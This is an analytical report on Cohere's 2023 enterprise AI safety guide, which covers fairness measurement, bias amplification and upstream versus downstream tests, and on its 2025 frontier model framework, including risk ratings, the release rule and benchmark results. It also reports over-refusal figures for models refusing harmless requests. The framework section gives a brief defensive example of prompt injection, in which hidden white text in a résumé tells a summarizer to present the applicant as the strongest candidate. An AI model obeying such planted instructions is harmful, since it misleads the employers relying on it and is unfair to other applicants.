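# Cohere's Enterprise Guide to AI Safety and its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework

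## What the guide is, who wrote it and when

The Enterprise Guide to AI Safety is an article of about 2,500 words in which Cohere, a Canadian artificial intelligence company, explains to business customers what "AI safety" means. Cohere first published it on 14 November 2023. It is now on the company's blog as Cohere's *Unpacking AI safety for enterprises* (2023), its title since 5 June 2025. The article is mainly about fairness, meaning whether a language model serves some groups of people worse than others, and how to measure this. It is organized under seven themes. Cohere presents it as an introduction to "near-term threats", not a full review of the field, and ends it with the email address of its sales team.

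The guide is often discussed together with Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, published in February 2025, which describes how the company identifies risks and decides that a model is ready for customers. Cohere recommends the guide to those customers in the framework. The guide is mostly about bias and measurement. The framework contains most of the material on security and misuse, and most of Cohere's case against planning around catastrophic risks, which are risks of very large-scale harm, such as AI help with biological weapons or loss of control over autonomous systems.

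### Cohere and private deployment

Cohere started in Toronto in 2019. It builds large language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce new text. It sells these models to businesses and governments and focuses less on consumers than OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). Customers typically use them for customer support, searching financial records, analysing contracts and answering employees' questions about company policy. In October 2026 the Canadian government committed up to C$1.6 billion to a stake in the company, alongside private investors including Nvidia and Bell, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

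Much of Cohere's appeal to banks, hospitals and public bodies comes from private deployment, in which the model runs on systems the customer controls. Cohere supplies the model in software containers, and the customer installs and operates it. The *Private Deployment Overview* describes two versions. In an on-premises deployment, the customer buys servers and keeps them on its own site. In a virtual private cloud, the customer rents hardware from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft but still controls how the data is stored and processed. An on-premises system can also be air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. On its sales page *Private deployments*, Cohere promises customers that it has "zero access to the data you process".

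That promise covers content but not all usage data. Under Cohere's *Enterprise data commitments*, the company receives no prompts or outputs from private deployments, but it may receive some usage data if the contract allows it, such as how often the customer runs the model and for how long. On its own hosted platform, by contrast, Cohere logs prompts and outputs, normally deletes them after 30 days, and may have its safety staff read them if it detects possible misuse.

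Where Cohere can see how people use a model, it watches for malicious prompts and can cut off abusive accounts. In a private deployment it can do neither, and Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) assigns the monitoring to the customer. Protection then depends on what Cohere did to the model before handing it over and on what the customer does afterwards. A guide that tells customers how to think about safety therefore has a practical use, apart from any marketing value.

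### The authors and the date

Two people signed the guide. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant appears in the biographical notes as Cohere's Head of AI Safety, based in the London office. Maximilian Mozes appears as "Manager of Technical Staff at DataStruct", which is odd for the co-author of a Cohere publication. The likeliest explanation is that someone updated the line after Mozes changed jobs. A summary of a Cohere newsletter from November 2023, in Plushcap's *Future-Proof Your AI Strategy*, credits the guide to "Cohere's experts". (Plushcap is a website that catalogues companies' blog posts.)

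An editor's note at the top of the Enterprise Guide to AI Safety gives 14 November 2023 as its original publication date. Cohere's newsletter *Future-Proof Your AI Strategy* (2023), dated 30 November 2023, supports this, since it already mentioned the guide by name, according to Plushcap's summary. Readers often date the guide to February 2025, an easy mistake because Cohere's framework of that month links to it twice, in the parts on customers' own testing and on transparency, without giving its date.

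There is also good evidence that the old and new titles belong to the same article. The web address behind the framework's two links still contains the old title, but it opens Cohere's *Unpacking AI safety for enterprises* (2023), with the same editor's note and the same seven themes. (This copy shows the date 4 June 2026, so the date printed above the article is weak evidence of its age.) Plushcap lists the two titles separately. The summary in Plushcap's *The Enterprise Guide to AI Safety* describes seven themes built on principles of algorithmic fairness, as in the current text. That entry gives the length as 2,460 words, and Plushcap's *Unpacking AI safety for enterprises* gives 2,492. The editor's note would account for about ten of the 32 extra words.

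This report relies on the 2025 version of the guide because no copy of the November 2023 page has been found. Individual sentences may differ between the two versions, even though their lengths match.

The correction changes how one should read the guide, which says almost nothing about severe risks. In November 2023 Cohere had not yet promised any government a plan for those risks, so the guide cannot have been a response to such a promise. But Cohere had made the promise by February 2025, when it was still recommending the guide, and it republished the guide four months later, apparently with few changes.

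### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the concept to 2023 and the first pilot to that September, two months before Cohere published the guide.

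Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone without training substantial help towards a biological weapon, and then tests new models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to take the steps it set out beforehand, which might include tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), limits on who may use it, or no release at all. Developers set the threshold early so that nobody has to argue about where it lies once a valuable model is ready to sell.

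At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, Cohere among them, agreed to a set of voluntary promises along these lines. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official publication, dated 21 May 2024, and AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. The companies undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Three of the more specific undertakings matter for Cohere:

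- Under paragraph II, each company sets out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of situations that would cross them.
- Under paragraph IV, each company sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
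- Under paragraph VII, each company reports publicly on how it is carrying all this out, with exceptions for sensitive information.

The commitments give companies some discretion. A company may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which customers use the model, but it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed it. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A smaller developer might argue that its models are not advanced enough to qualify. That would be awkward for Cohere, which had described itself to the US Senate as a "frontier foundational model developer" and put the word "frontier" in the title of its own framework.

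Cohere announced the framework on 11 February 2025, during the Paris AI Action Summit, meeting the deadline. In the announcement, *Introducing Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) presents the document as part of several industry commitments, including those from Seoul, and writes, "We are not focused on speculative risks". The company focuses instead on what it calls "evidenced risks", meaning risks that are known, measured or observable today. It is harder to judge whether a framework built on that principle can satisfy a promise about severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such documents, includes Cohere's among twelve published policies, but METR warns that inclusion does not mean it endorses a policy's substance. The index also lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had published nothing by the time METR compiled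 it.

### Cohere's position in 2023

Prioritizing present-day risks was already company policy when the guide appeared. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’* (Mollman, 2023), an article in Fortune, reports on a June 2023 Financial Times interview with Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder and chief executive. Gomez considered a takeover by a superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable, and called it "an absurd use of our time" to spend all of it debating human extinction. He wanted people to discuss instead large numbers of fake social media accounts that could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus, and chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight.

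On 12 September 2023 Cohere joined seven other companies in a second round of voluntary commitments to the White House. The fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), covers several topics that the guide took up two months later. The companies promised to research bias and discrimination and to report publicly on their systems' limitations, including effects on fairness. They also promised to test the security of their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to cover biological and cyber risks in those tests. Cohere had therefore agreed to test for biological risks well before it signed anything in Seoul, but the guide doesn't mention them.

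*More companies agree to Biden’s voluntary commitment plan for managing AI risks* quotes Martin Kon, then Cohere's president, welcoming the commitments for recognising the "unique challenges, risks and opportunities" of enterprise AI. Gomez told Axios shortly afterwards that a consumer product puts the technology directly in the hands of people who may not understand it. An organisation that deploys a model, he said, usually has some expertise, but it needs protections that a casual user may not, above all an assurance that the model will not leak its confidential data. Gomez therefore thought the most useful regulation would set out the safeguards required for particular uses, such as medicine or law, so that companies like Cohere and their customers could go ahead with confidence.

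This is reasonable as an argument about priorities, since a bank that summarises loan files does face different problems from a teenager with a chatbot. It is weaker as an argument about what a model could do if misused, because the same model has the same abilities in either setting, and the only differences are who can reach it and who is watching. Gomez told Axios that much of what bad actors could do with open-source models was "very real", but expected most of the trouble to come from misinformation, mass phishing and loss of privacy, which are existing problems that AI would amplify. Gomez advised anyone drafting rules to "stay focused on the risks that are most likely", a test that does not consider how bad an unlikely event might be.

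Cohere put the same view to Congress on 22 October 2023 in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written submission to a series of Senate meetings on AI. The company acknowledged "significant risks", including bias, unreliability, toxic output, privacy and security, but called existential fear a distraction, and "one might argue a convenient distraction for incumbents". It asked for rules specific to each sector and proportionate to a company's size. It also wanted public money for research on imminent risks, and standard tests that would let outsiders compare models on accuracy, robustness and fairness.

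Cohere had a commercial reason for its view of the risks, as its larger rivals may have had for theirs. In the same four pages as its remark about incumbents, the company asked Washington to buy AI from newer firms, proposed tax credits for private businesses that did so, and warned of a "Big Tech" oligopoly. Rules built around extreme risks would probably have cost a young company more, relative to its size, than they would have cost Google. This does not make Cohere's view wrong, and the standard tests it called for would also have applied to Cohere.

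The guide came out three weeks after the submission. Eight days later, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, Gomez wrote to Cohere's staff criticising the "self righteousness" of effective altruism. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it worry about AI wiping out humanity. He added that Cohere was not "distracted by fantastic stories about doomsdays and terminators", according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere’s CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023). Goldfarb-Tarrant and Mozes are milder in the guide. They describe work on AI alignment as "emerging speculative thinking" and draw their seven themes from research on fairness.

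## The guide's seven themes

Cohere starts the guide by sorting harms into three kinds. An AI system can harm its users by exposing them to stereotypes or denying them a job. It can harm society through systematic errors, such as always failing for immigrants. Bad actors can also use it to harm society, for example with spam and misinformation. The first category is defined a little loosely, since the user of a hiring tool is normally the recruiter, not the rejected applicant. Most of the guide concerns the first two kinds. Bad actors come up again only in the seventh theme, in a passage on users who try to get forbidden material out of a model.

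### What harm is and how to measure it

In theme 1, Cohere borrows the distinction between allocational and representational harm from fairness research. Allocational harm means giving some groups a worse service or fewer resources than others, as when a model summarizes women's résumés less accurately than men's. Representational harm means demeaning or stereotyping a group, as when a model writes that women are bad at maths. A summarizer that often drops the accomplishments of female engineers does both, because it makes them lose interviews and makes female engineers in general look less able. A company that searches only for offensive text would miss a model that produces none but works less well for some groups.

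Allocational harm is easier to measure than representational harm, because a tester can compare a model's performance across groups. Representational harm has no standard measure. Cohere thinks the closest to one is "regard", a measure of how favourably a text presents a group of people, which Emily Sheng and colleagues introduced in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019).

Theme 2 is about how much output a tester has to read before a harm becomes visible. If someone asks a model which jobs women are good at and it lists only caregiving, one answer is enough to show the harm. Other harms are distributional, meaning they appear only across many outputs. Cohere's example is a story generator that is consistently slightly worse for women, which nobody would notice from one or two stories.

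A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose a bank runs a résumé summarizer on 100 men's résumés and 100 women's, and checks whether each summary keeps the candidate's key qualifications. The summarizer succeeds for 94 of the men and 88 of the women, so it fails twice as often for women (12 times) as for men (6 times).

A reader can't detect this gap from any single summary, because the summarizer sometimes omits engineering licences for both men and women. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, can miss this kind of distributional harm because it looks for individual bad outputs rather than differences in how often they occur. A tester who read ten of the women's summaries would have about a 28% chance of seeing no omission. Even 200 résumés are too few, because a summarizer that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap this large by chance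 about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need roughly 350 résumés from each group.

Researchers who audit hiring models work at a much larger scale. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan. In that study, three language models scored sets of 80 equally qualified candidates against job descriptions, producing about 9 million data points.

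A larger sample would show that the gap is real but not what causes it. The women in the sample might have more career breaks, or work in fields that the summarizer handles badly. Cohere calls a comparison like the bank's an observational study and contrasts it with an interventional one, in which the tester changes one thing and runs the model again. The bank could take the 100 men's résumés, replace only the names with women's names, and summarize them again. If the score fell from 94 to 88 on repeated runs, the names would be the cause. If it stayed at 94, women would still be getting worse summaries, and the bank would have to look for the cause elsewhere in the résumés. Cohere warns that even if a swap shows that the model reacts to the name, it may not explain why.

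Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, the guide's first-named author, later worked on a study of this type, *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put names typical of Black women, white women, Black men and white men on otherwise identical résumés. Six language models summarized the résumés, and four retrieval models ranked them against job advertisements. The researchers compared the summaries on reading ease, reading time, tone, subjectivity and regard, after checking with human resources staff that these measures reflected what recruiters notice. Changing the name's apparent race produced statistically significant differences in up to 20% of comparisons, while changing its apparent gender did so in at most 3%.

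The rankings were far less stable. When Seshadri and colleagues changed the name on a résumé that had ranked in the top five for a job, it fell out of the top five about 46% of the time on average. They also replaced names with others from the same group, a control the bank would need, and separately added a few typing errors. These changes sometimes moved the rankings about as much as a change of race or gender did. The candidate loses the interview whatever the cause, but part of what looks like prejudice in a name-swap test may be general instability.

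The study only partly supports the guide's example, in which a model summarizes women's résumés less accurately. Gender made almost no difference to the summaries, but the team measured style and tone and did not count missing qualifications. A summary could also keep every qualification and still put one candidate at a disadvantage, since *Bias in the Tails* (2026) links unstable hiring decisions to evaluative wording that varies with the candidate's name.

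Of the four models in the study, Cohere's own ranking model changed its rankings least when the team swapped names, but it also selected the most uneven mix of groups. White women were the largest group in its top tenth of résumés for 48% of job advertisements, and Black men for 4%. A company could have called this model the fairest or the least fair of the four, depending on which test it chose.

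Cohere addresses this kind of choice in theme 6, where it breaks a safety measurement into three steps. The developer first sets a goal, such as "minoritized groups shouldn't face distressing chatbot content". They then turn the goal into a concept, here hate speech in the model's outputs, and finally turn the concept into something they can count. In Cohere's example, an output is toxic if an automated scorer rates it above 0.9, and the rate of toxic outputs should be equal across all groups.

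A chatbot could pass that test and fail the goal in several ways:

- It could be equally abusive to everyone. If 50 of every 1,000 replies to each group score above 0.9, the rates are equal, and minority users still face distressing content.
- It could stay just under the line. If one group receives 200 replies that score 0.85 and another receives ten, both groups have a toxicity rate of zero.
- It could be condescending in polite language, which a scorer trained to detect abuse may rate as harmless.
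- The scorer itself could be biased. If it rates harmless mentions of a group as toxic, a developer can equalize the rates by making the chatbot mention that group less often. Cohere elsewhere lists this kind of exclusion as a harm, under the name "erasure".

The last problem is real. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a Google DeepMind paper, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that filters for toxic language remove content from some groups disproportionately. They also argue that evaluation is "never neutral", because someone has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough. Cohere's remedy is to write these decisions down. A reader of the test could then see that 0.9 was a choice and ask for the reason, but the choice could still be a poor one.

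### Where harm enters

In theme 3, Cohere disputes the idea that models merely copy the world's biases. It argues that training data already differ from the world, that developers add bias through other choices, and that models then exaggerate what they learned.

To illustrate the gap between data and the world, Cohere writes that women made up about 40% of US doctors but only 9% of the doctors in a set of news stories. It attributes these figures to 2016 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with related meanings have similar numbers. Neither figure is in the group's 2016 paper *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* or its companion from the same year, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*. Bolukbasi and colleagues did show that embeddings trained on Google News completed "father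 is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

The 9% probably comes from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), which reports that 9.2% of mentions of "doctor" in a large collection of web news were female. A few famous doctors could account for many of those mentions. The 40% looks high for 2016. Women were 34% of employed physicians and surgeons in 2011 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011*, 2012) and 35.2% of active physicians in 2017 (Becker's Hospital Review, *4 findings on active physicians*). The share had reached 39.2% by 2025 (Association of American Medical Colleges, *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings*, 2026). The definition of a doctor varies slightly among these counts, so Cohere may have used another series. The wrong citation matters more than the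 few percentage points, because comparing 35% with 9% supports the same argument.

To show the influence of other choices, Cohere reproduces a diagram from *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, by MIT researchers Suresh and Guttag (2019). The paper divides the sources of harm into six categories, from collecting data to using the finished system. Suresh and Guttag argue that the term "biased data" covers too many different problems to help anyone fix them. For example, collecting more women's résumés would do little for a résumé summarizer that developers had tested only on men's.

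Rudinger and colleagues also found a clear case of amplification, although Cohere does not mention it. They tested three systems for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They wrote 720 sentences about 60 occupations, in versions that differed only in the pronoun or in how the sentence named the other person. Women were 38.5% of managers in US employment data, and 5.18% of mentions of "manager" in the news text referred to women, but the three systems never treated a manager as female. This is partly because a system has to pick one answer. If it always picks the more likely one, a 60–40 split in the data becomes 100–0 in the output.

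Cohere adds, without citing a study, that amplification does not currently lessen as models get larger. This claim is unproven, and recent evidence is thin. Seshadri and colleagues compared three smaller language models with three larger ones and found some indication that the smaller models' summaries changed more with the name. If anything, that counts against Cohere's claim, but it is not a measure of amplification, which requires comparing a model's output with its training data. Most developers keep that data private.

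### Where to test

Theme 4 is that safety depends on what a system is used for. Cohere contrasts content moderation, where wrongly deleting the posts of minority speakers has been especially harmful, with résumé screening, where wrongly rejecting a qualified person is worse than interviewing an unqualified one. Cohere also writes that a system can rarely satisfy every definition of fairness at once. This table illustrates the conflict with invented numbers.

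| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants who pass the screen | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass the screen | 5 | 8 |
| Share of qualified applicants who pass | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The screen passes 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, so in one sense it treats them alike. But the people who pass from group B are less often qualified, because fewer of that group's applicants were qualified in the first place. To raise the qualified share of group B's passing applicants to 89% while still passing its 16 qualified applicants, the employer could pass no more than two unqualified people from group B, which would hold that group's unqualified applicants to a stricter standard than group A's. Researchers call equality in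 the fifth row "equality of opportunity" and equality in the last row "predictive parity". An employer who cares most about not rejecting qualified people would choose equality of opportunity.

Cohere concludes from this that "Blanket universal standards won't work", though three weeks earlier it had asked the US Senate for standard tests of fairness. The two positions are compatible if a standard sets how companies choose and report a measure but lets the measure itself depend on the application. Weidinger and colleagues hold roughly this view. They agree that context decides whether an ability causes harm, but they still want systematic, standardized evaluation.

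Theme 5 has the largest practical consequences. Cohere writes that there is "no clear link" between fixing a model upstream, before anyone builds it into a product, and reducing harm downstream, in the product people use. Goldfarb-Tarrant had led one of the main experiments on this at the University of Edinburgh, published as *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020). The team trained word embeddings and scored them with the most common upstream test, which checks, for instance, whether male words sit closer to career words and female words closer to family words. They then built the embeddings into systems for coreference resolution or hate speech detection, and measured how much worse each system performed for one group than for another. They repeated this after deliberately making the embeddings less or more biased,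 across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish.

If the upstream test were a good predictor, the two scores would have risen and fallen together. For coreference, they were moderately correlated for one type of embedding and not significantly correlated for the other. For hate speech in English, they had no overall correlation because one method of altering the embeddings produced a positive correlation and the other a negative one. Spanish showed no consistent pattern either.

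Later work has refined this result without overturning it. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with upstream and downstream tests that use the same words. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examines a strong correlation that earlier researchers had found using the same dataset for both tests. When the upstream test used a different dataset, the correlation disappeared, and the upstream score explained only 2.5% of the variation downstream. Upstream tests seem to predict well mainly when they closely resemble the final task, and a company that can build such a test could usually test the final task itself.

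Cohere's statement that studies found no downstream improvement from upstream fixes is too strong, although "no clear link" is fair. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that after bias was reduced in a language model, the improvement could carry over when the model was trained further for particular tasks without any more bias reduction. The paper tested this on four tasks, including hate speech detection and predicting occupations from short biographies.

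The early experiments used systems much simpler than today's language models, and the downstream tasks in the Edinburgh study were all classification, where a system picks a label rather than writing text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected the relationship to be less clear in more complicated models. The newest work so far supports this expectation. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes that the associations a model has learned between groups and status are a poor guide to whether its decisions are biased.

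Upstream tests still have some value as warnings that a system needs a closer look. Rudinger and colleagues point out that their test sentences can demonstrate bias in a system but cannot prove its absence, so the product needs testing even after a good upstream score. This leaves much of the work to Cohere's customers, which is convenient for Cohere, but the evidence on social bias mostly supports it. None of these experiments covers other hazards. For example, they don't test whether a model's knowledge of pathogens predicts misuse.

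### Whether safety costs performance

The last theme is that there "isn't always" a trade-off between safety and performance. Cohere's main example is a model that learns from an engineering firm's past hiring decisions. If the firm mostly hired men, the model can predict those decisions well by recommending men, a shortcut that doesn't require learning much about engineering skill. When a developer removes the information about gender, the model's score on the old records drops because it no longer reproduces their bias. The same model may do better on new, balanced data, since it had to learn something about skill.

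Bolukbasi and colleagues provide some experimental support. They altered an embedding so that words such as "nurse" were equally close to "he" and "she". The share of its top 150 gender analogies that crowd workers judged to be stereotypes fell from 19% to 6%, and its scores on three standard tests of word meaning dropped by at most 0.4 points. The fix may have been shallow, though, because related words stay clustered together after this type of change. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided such methods in their own experiment for that reason, expecting the upstream score to improve while the downstream bias stayed the same. For language models, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* cites a 2022 survey which found that better bias scores could come with changes in a model's general language ability. That makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes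 from reduced bias.

Cohere concedes that some safety measures hurt performance. An instruction such as "don't generate anything illegal/unethical" is too vague to apply consistently, and trying to apply it can lower the quality of the training data. Teaching a model to refuse malicious requests also conflicts with the rest of its training, which rewards it for following instructions. Cohere proposes better data and techniques. The only technique it names is tracking how users behave, in addition to blocking individual outputs, and in a private deployment only the customer can do this tracking.

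## How the February 2025 framework selects risks and approves models

Cohere's announcement of the framework gives three principles: addressing "evidenced risks", judging them in the setting where customers will use the model, and managing them throughout development. The framework has five parts. Three cover finding risks, reducing them and confirming that the reductions work. The other two, publishing documentation and supporting outside research, have little bearing on whether a model goes on sale. The guide's résumé summarizer reappears in the framework as the first of four rated risks, which makes it a good example to follow through the process.

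### Finding and rating a risk

Cohere identifies risks by looking at what language models do well and where they tend to fail, and concentrates on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring." For example, customers use models to summarize text because models are good at it. But the training data may underrepresent some groups or describe them in outdated ways, so worse summaries for those groups are a likely unintended harm. Cohere separates these harms from malicious use, such as asking a model to help with cybercrime.

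Cohere also looks for weaknesses in the surrounding system. It draws on OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, and on MITRE's ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI. It tries to predict how an attacker might exploit a customer's setup. A résumé summarizer could be vulnerable to prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in the text that a model reads. An applicant could add a line in white type telling the model to describe them as the strongest candidate.

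Cohere then rates how likely and how severe each harm would be in a particular business setting. It offers these four ratings as illustrations:

| Harm | Business setting | Intent | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | Summarizing résumés for hiring managers | Unintentional | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Unintentional | Medium to high | Medium to high |
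| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Malicious | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Malicious | Low | High to very high |

Cohere gives both "low" ratings because businesses normally control how staff use company tools. A bank employee who asks the office AI assistant for malware is probably logged in under their own name on a system the bank can monitor, and could lose their job, so anyone who wanted malware would do better to look elsewhere.

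This is plausible for office staff but less so when a customer opens the model to the public, and Cohere's own examples include answering questions from people outside the company. It doesn't apply to models that anyone can download. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on the language model of that name, treats such releases as a separate setting in which Cohere doesn't control how people use the model. In 2026 Cohere advertised a newer model, Command A+, as "available open-source". Cohere acknowledges in the framework that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot, but it gives no ratings for a chatbot or for downloaded models.

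How Cohere uses the ratings is also unclear. The framework contains no method for combining a low likelihood with a very high severity, so a reader can't tell whether child abuse material should get more or less attention than discrimination.

### The main safeguards

For the résumé summarizer, the first safeguards apply to the training data. Cohere resamples, reweights and rebalances datasets to correct for groups that are missing or poorly represented. Cohere's list of what can go wrong at each stage of development resembles the MIT diagram in the guide. Both include outdated data and models that work less well for smaller groups than for the majority.

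Most of the other safeguards concern security. Cohere applies them in layers, so an attacker who gets past one still faces others. Staff log in with multifactor authentication and can access only what their role requires, with tighter limits for the weights of unreleased models. Cohere also pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities and updates the software containers that private customers run. Before a significant release, an independent firm runs a penetration test, trying to break into the containers and models as an attacker would. These measures help protect applicants' personal data, but they won't make a summary fairer.

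Customers can adjust a model's limits through a feature called Safety Modes. A newspaper that needs to write about violent events could choose "contextual" mode. An employer giving the model to a large workforce might prefer "strict" mode, which blocks profanity, explicit content and violence.

Cohere also tries to limit over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Over-refusal can itself be harmful, for example if the model refuses to summarize non-English résumés more often than English ones. It is partly a side effect of safety training, in which many examples show the model refusing. According to *Command A*, Cohere balances these with examples that the model should answer. Some are requests for facts about sensitive topics, and others sound dangerous but are harmless.

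### Testing and the release rule

Before a launch, Cohere runs a final set of performance and safety tests. It uses public and internal benchmarks. It also does red teaming during development and after launch. In one exercise, the testers reworded safety instructions to see whether a model would still follow them. Cohere turned the results into a test that it ran on later versions.

*Command A* includes a hiring test based on the name-swap study that Goldfarb-Tarrant worked on. Each model summarized how well candidates suited a job, and Cohere ran every case five times because a model's output varies. Changing gender made no significant difference to Command A's summaries, and changing race made a significant difference in about 1% of comparisons. This is a good result for the summaries, but the test left out the ranking stage, which Cohere notes in the same report matters more for fairness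 in hiring.

The chief executive delegates the final decision on a release to the Chief Scientist. Cohere has since hired Joelle Pineau as chief AI officer, according to The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026). That post isn't in the framework, so it is unclear whether the Chief Scientist still makes the decision.

Cohere considers a model acceptable if tests show "no significant regressions" compared with versions it has already launched. It calls this its "bright line", but it doesn't define "significant", so small declines could add up over successive versions. For example, if Cohere disregarded any increase of less than two percentage points in unsafe answers to risky test prompts, each new version could be 1.5 points worse than the last and still pass. After six updates, the rate of unsafe answers would have almost doubled, from 10% to 19%.

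Cohere may instead mean statistical significance, in which case the result depends on how many prompts are tested. If each version answered 500 prompts, a fall from 450 safe answers to 430, or 4 percentage points, would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level. With 5,000 prompts per version, even a 1.5-point fall would be significant. A company could then pass more easily by testing with fewer prompts, though there is no sign that Cohere does this.

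The wording also allows a stricter reading. Cohere adds in the same sentence that "performance and security is maintained or improved" with every significant new version, and it promises to investigate and mitigate any performance regression it finds. It also refers to earlier "versions" in the plural, and if a new model had to match the best of them on every test, small declines could not add up. Cohere could settle the question by publishing the margin it allows on each test.

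Under either reading, the rule sets no absolute level of safety, so a model that is as unsafe as its predecessor passes. The results in *Command A* show why this matters. Cohere gave several models prompts designed to draw out unsafe content, without any Safety Mode, and had another language model judge the answers. It also measured over-refusal with the public test XSTest and a test of its own. The table compares Command A with its predecessor, Command R+ Refresh, and with a competitor from Anthropic.

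| | Command R+ Refresh | Command A | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, average of five categories | 30.2% | 70.4% | 80.0% |
| Safe answers, child sexual exploitation | 45.9% | 87.5% | 98.5% |
| Safe answers, self-harm | 21.9% | 61.2% | 90.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.8% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, Cohere's test | 5.3% | 7.1% | 4.1% |

Command A was much safer than the model it replaced, and it came third among the nine large models in the comparison. But Command R+ Refresh had given unsafe answers to more than half of the prompts on child sexual exploitation, and a successor that did equally badly would have met the rule. Command A still failed on one in eight of these prompts. A customer's own filters might catch many of the unsafe answers, and some competitors did worse, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered safely only 33.7% of the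 time in this category.

The last row shows a small decline. The published percentages would fit a test of 170 prompts, which would mean that Command A wrongly refused 12 requests and its predecessor nine, a difference too small to mean much. The same report contains a harder case among smaller models. Command R7B answered safely 58.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the older Command R Refresh, but it wrongly refused 11.8% of requests on Cohere's test, compared with 2.4%. Cohere's rule gives no guidance on how to weigh such a gain against such a loss when deciding whether to release a model.

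The published safety scores also don't measure malware or insecure code, which are both in the framework's own risk table. The average covers five categories, and the other three are misinformation, sexual content, and violence and hate.

### What the framework keeps from the guide

Much of the framework follows the guide. Cohere told customers in 2023 that safety depends on what a system is for, and in the framework it rates each harm for a particular use. It also warned that red teaming can miss harms that appear only across many outputs, and it now combines red teaming with benchmarks and fairness tests. In both documents, Cohere expects further testing of the finished product.

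The framework's biggest change is its emphasis on security, which the guide barely discusses. In the framework, Cohere writes that businesses consider a model safe to use only if it avoids harmful outputs and nobody can breach the systems and data around it. The framework recommends a separate AI Security Guide alongside the Enterprise Guide to AI Safety. *Enterprise AI security*, by Prutha Parikh, introduces the security guide, which describes for customers' security teams realistic attacks on applications built with language models and the steps a company can take against them in a private deployment. Parikh is Cohere's Head of Security, according to a speaker profile from the security conference BSidesSF (2025). Cohere has since appointed Jaya Baloo as its first chief information security officer.

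Cohere wrote under the guide's fifth theme that "model-level safety assessments don't yet predict real-world outcomes", yet under its release rule it approves new models largely on the basis of such assessments. The framework's example benchmark is BOLD, which scores how a model continues sentences about different groups of people. By the guide's reasoning, a steady BOLD score is weak evidence that a bank's résumé summarizer treats women fairly.

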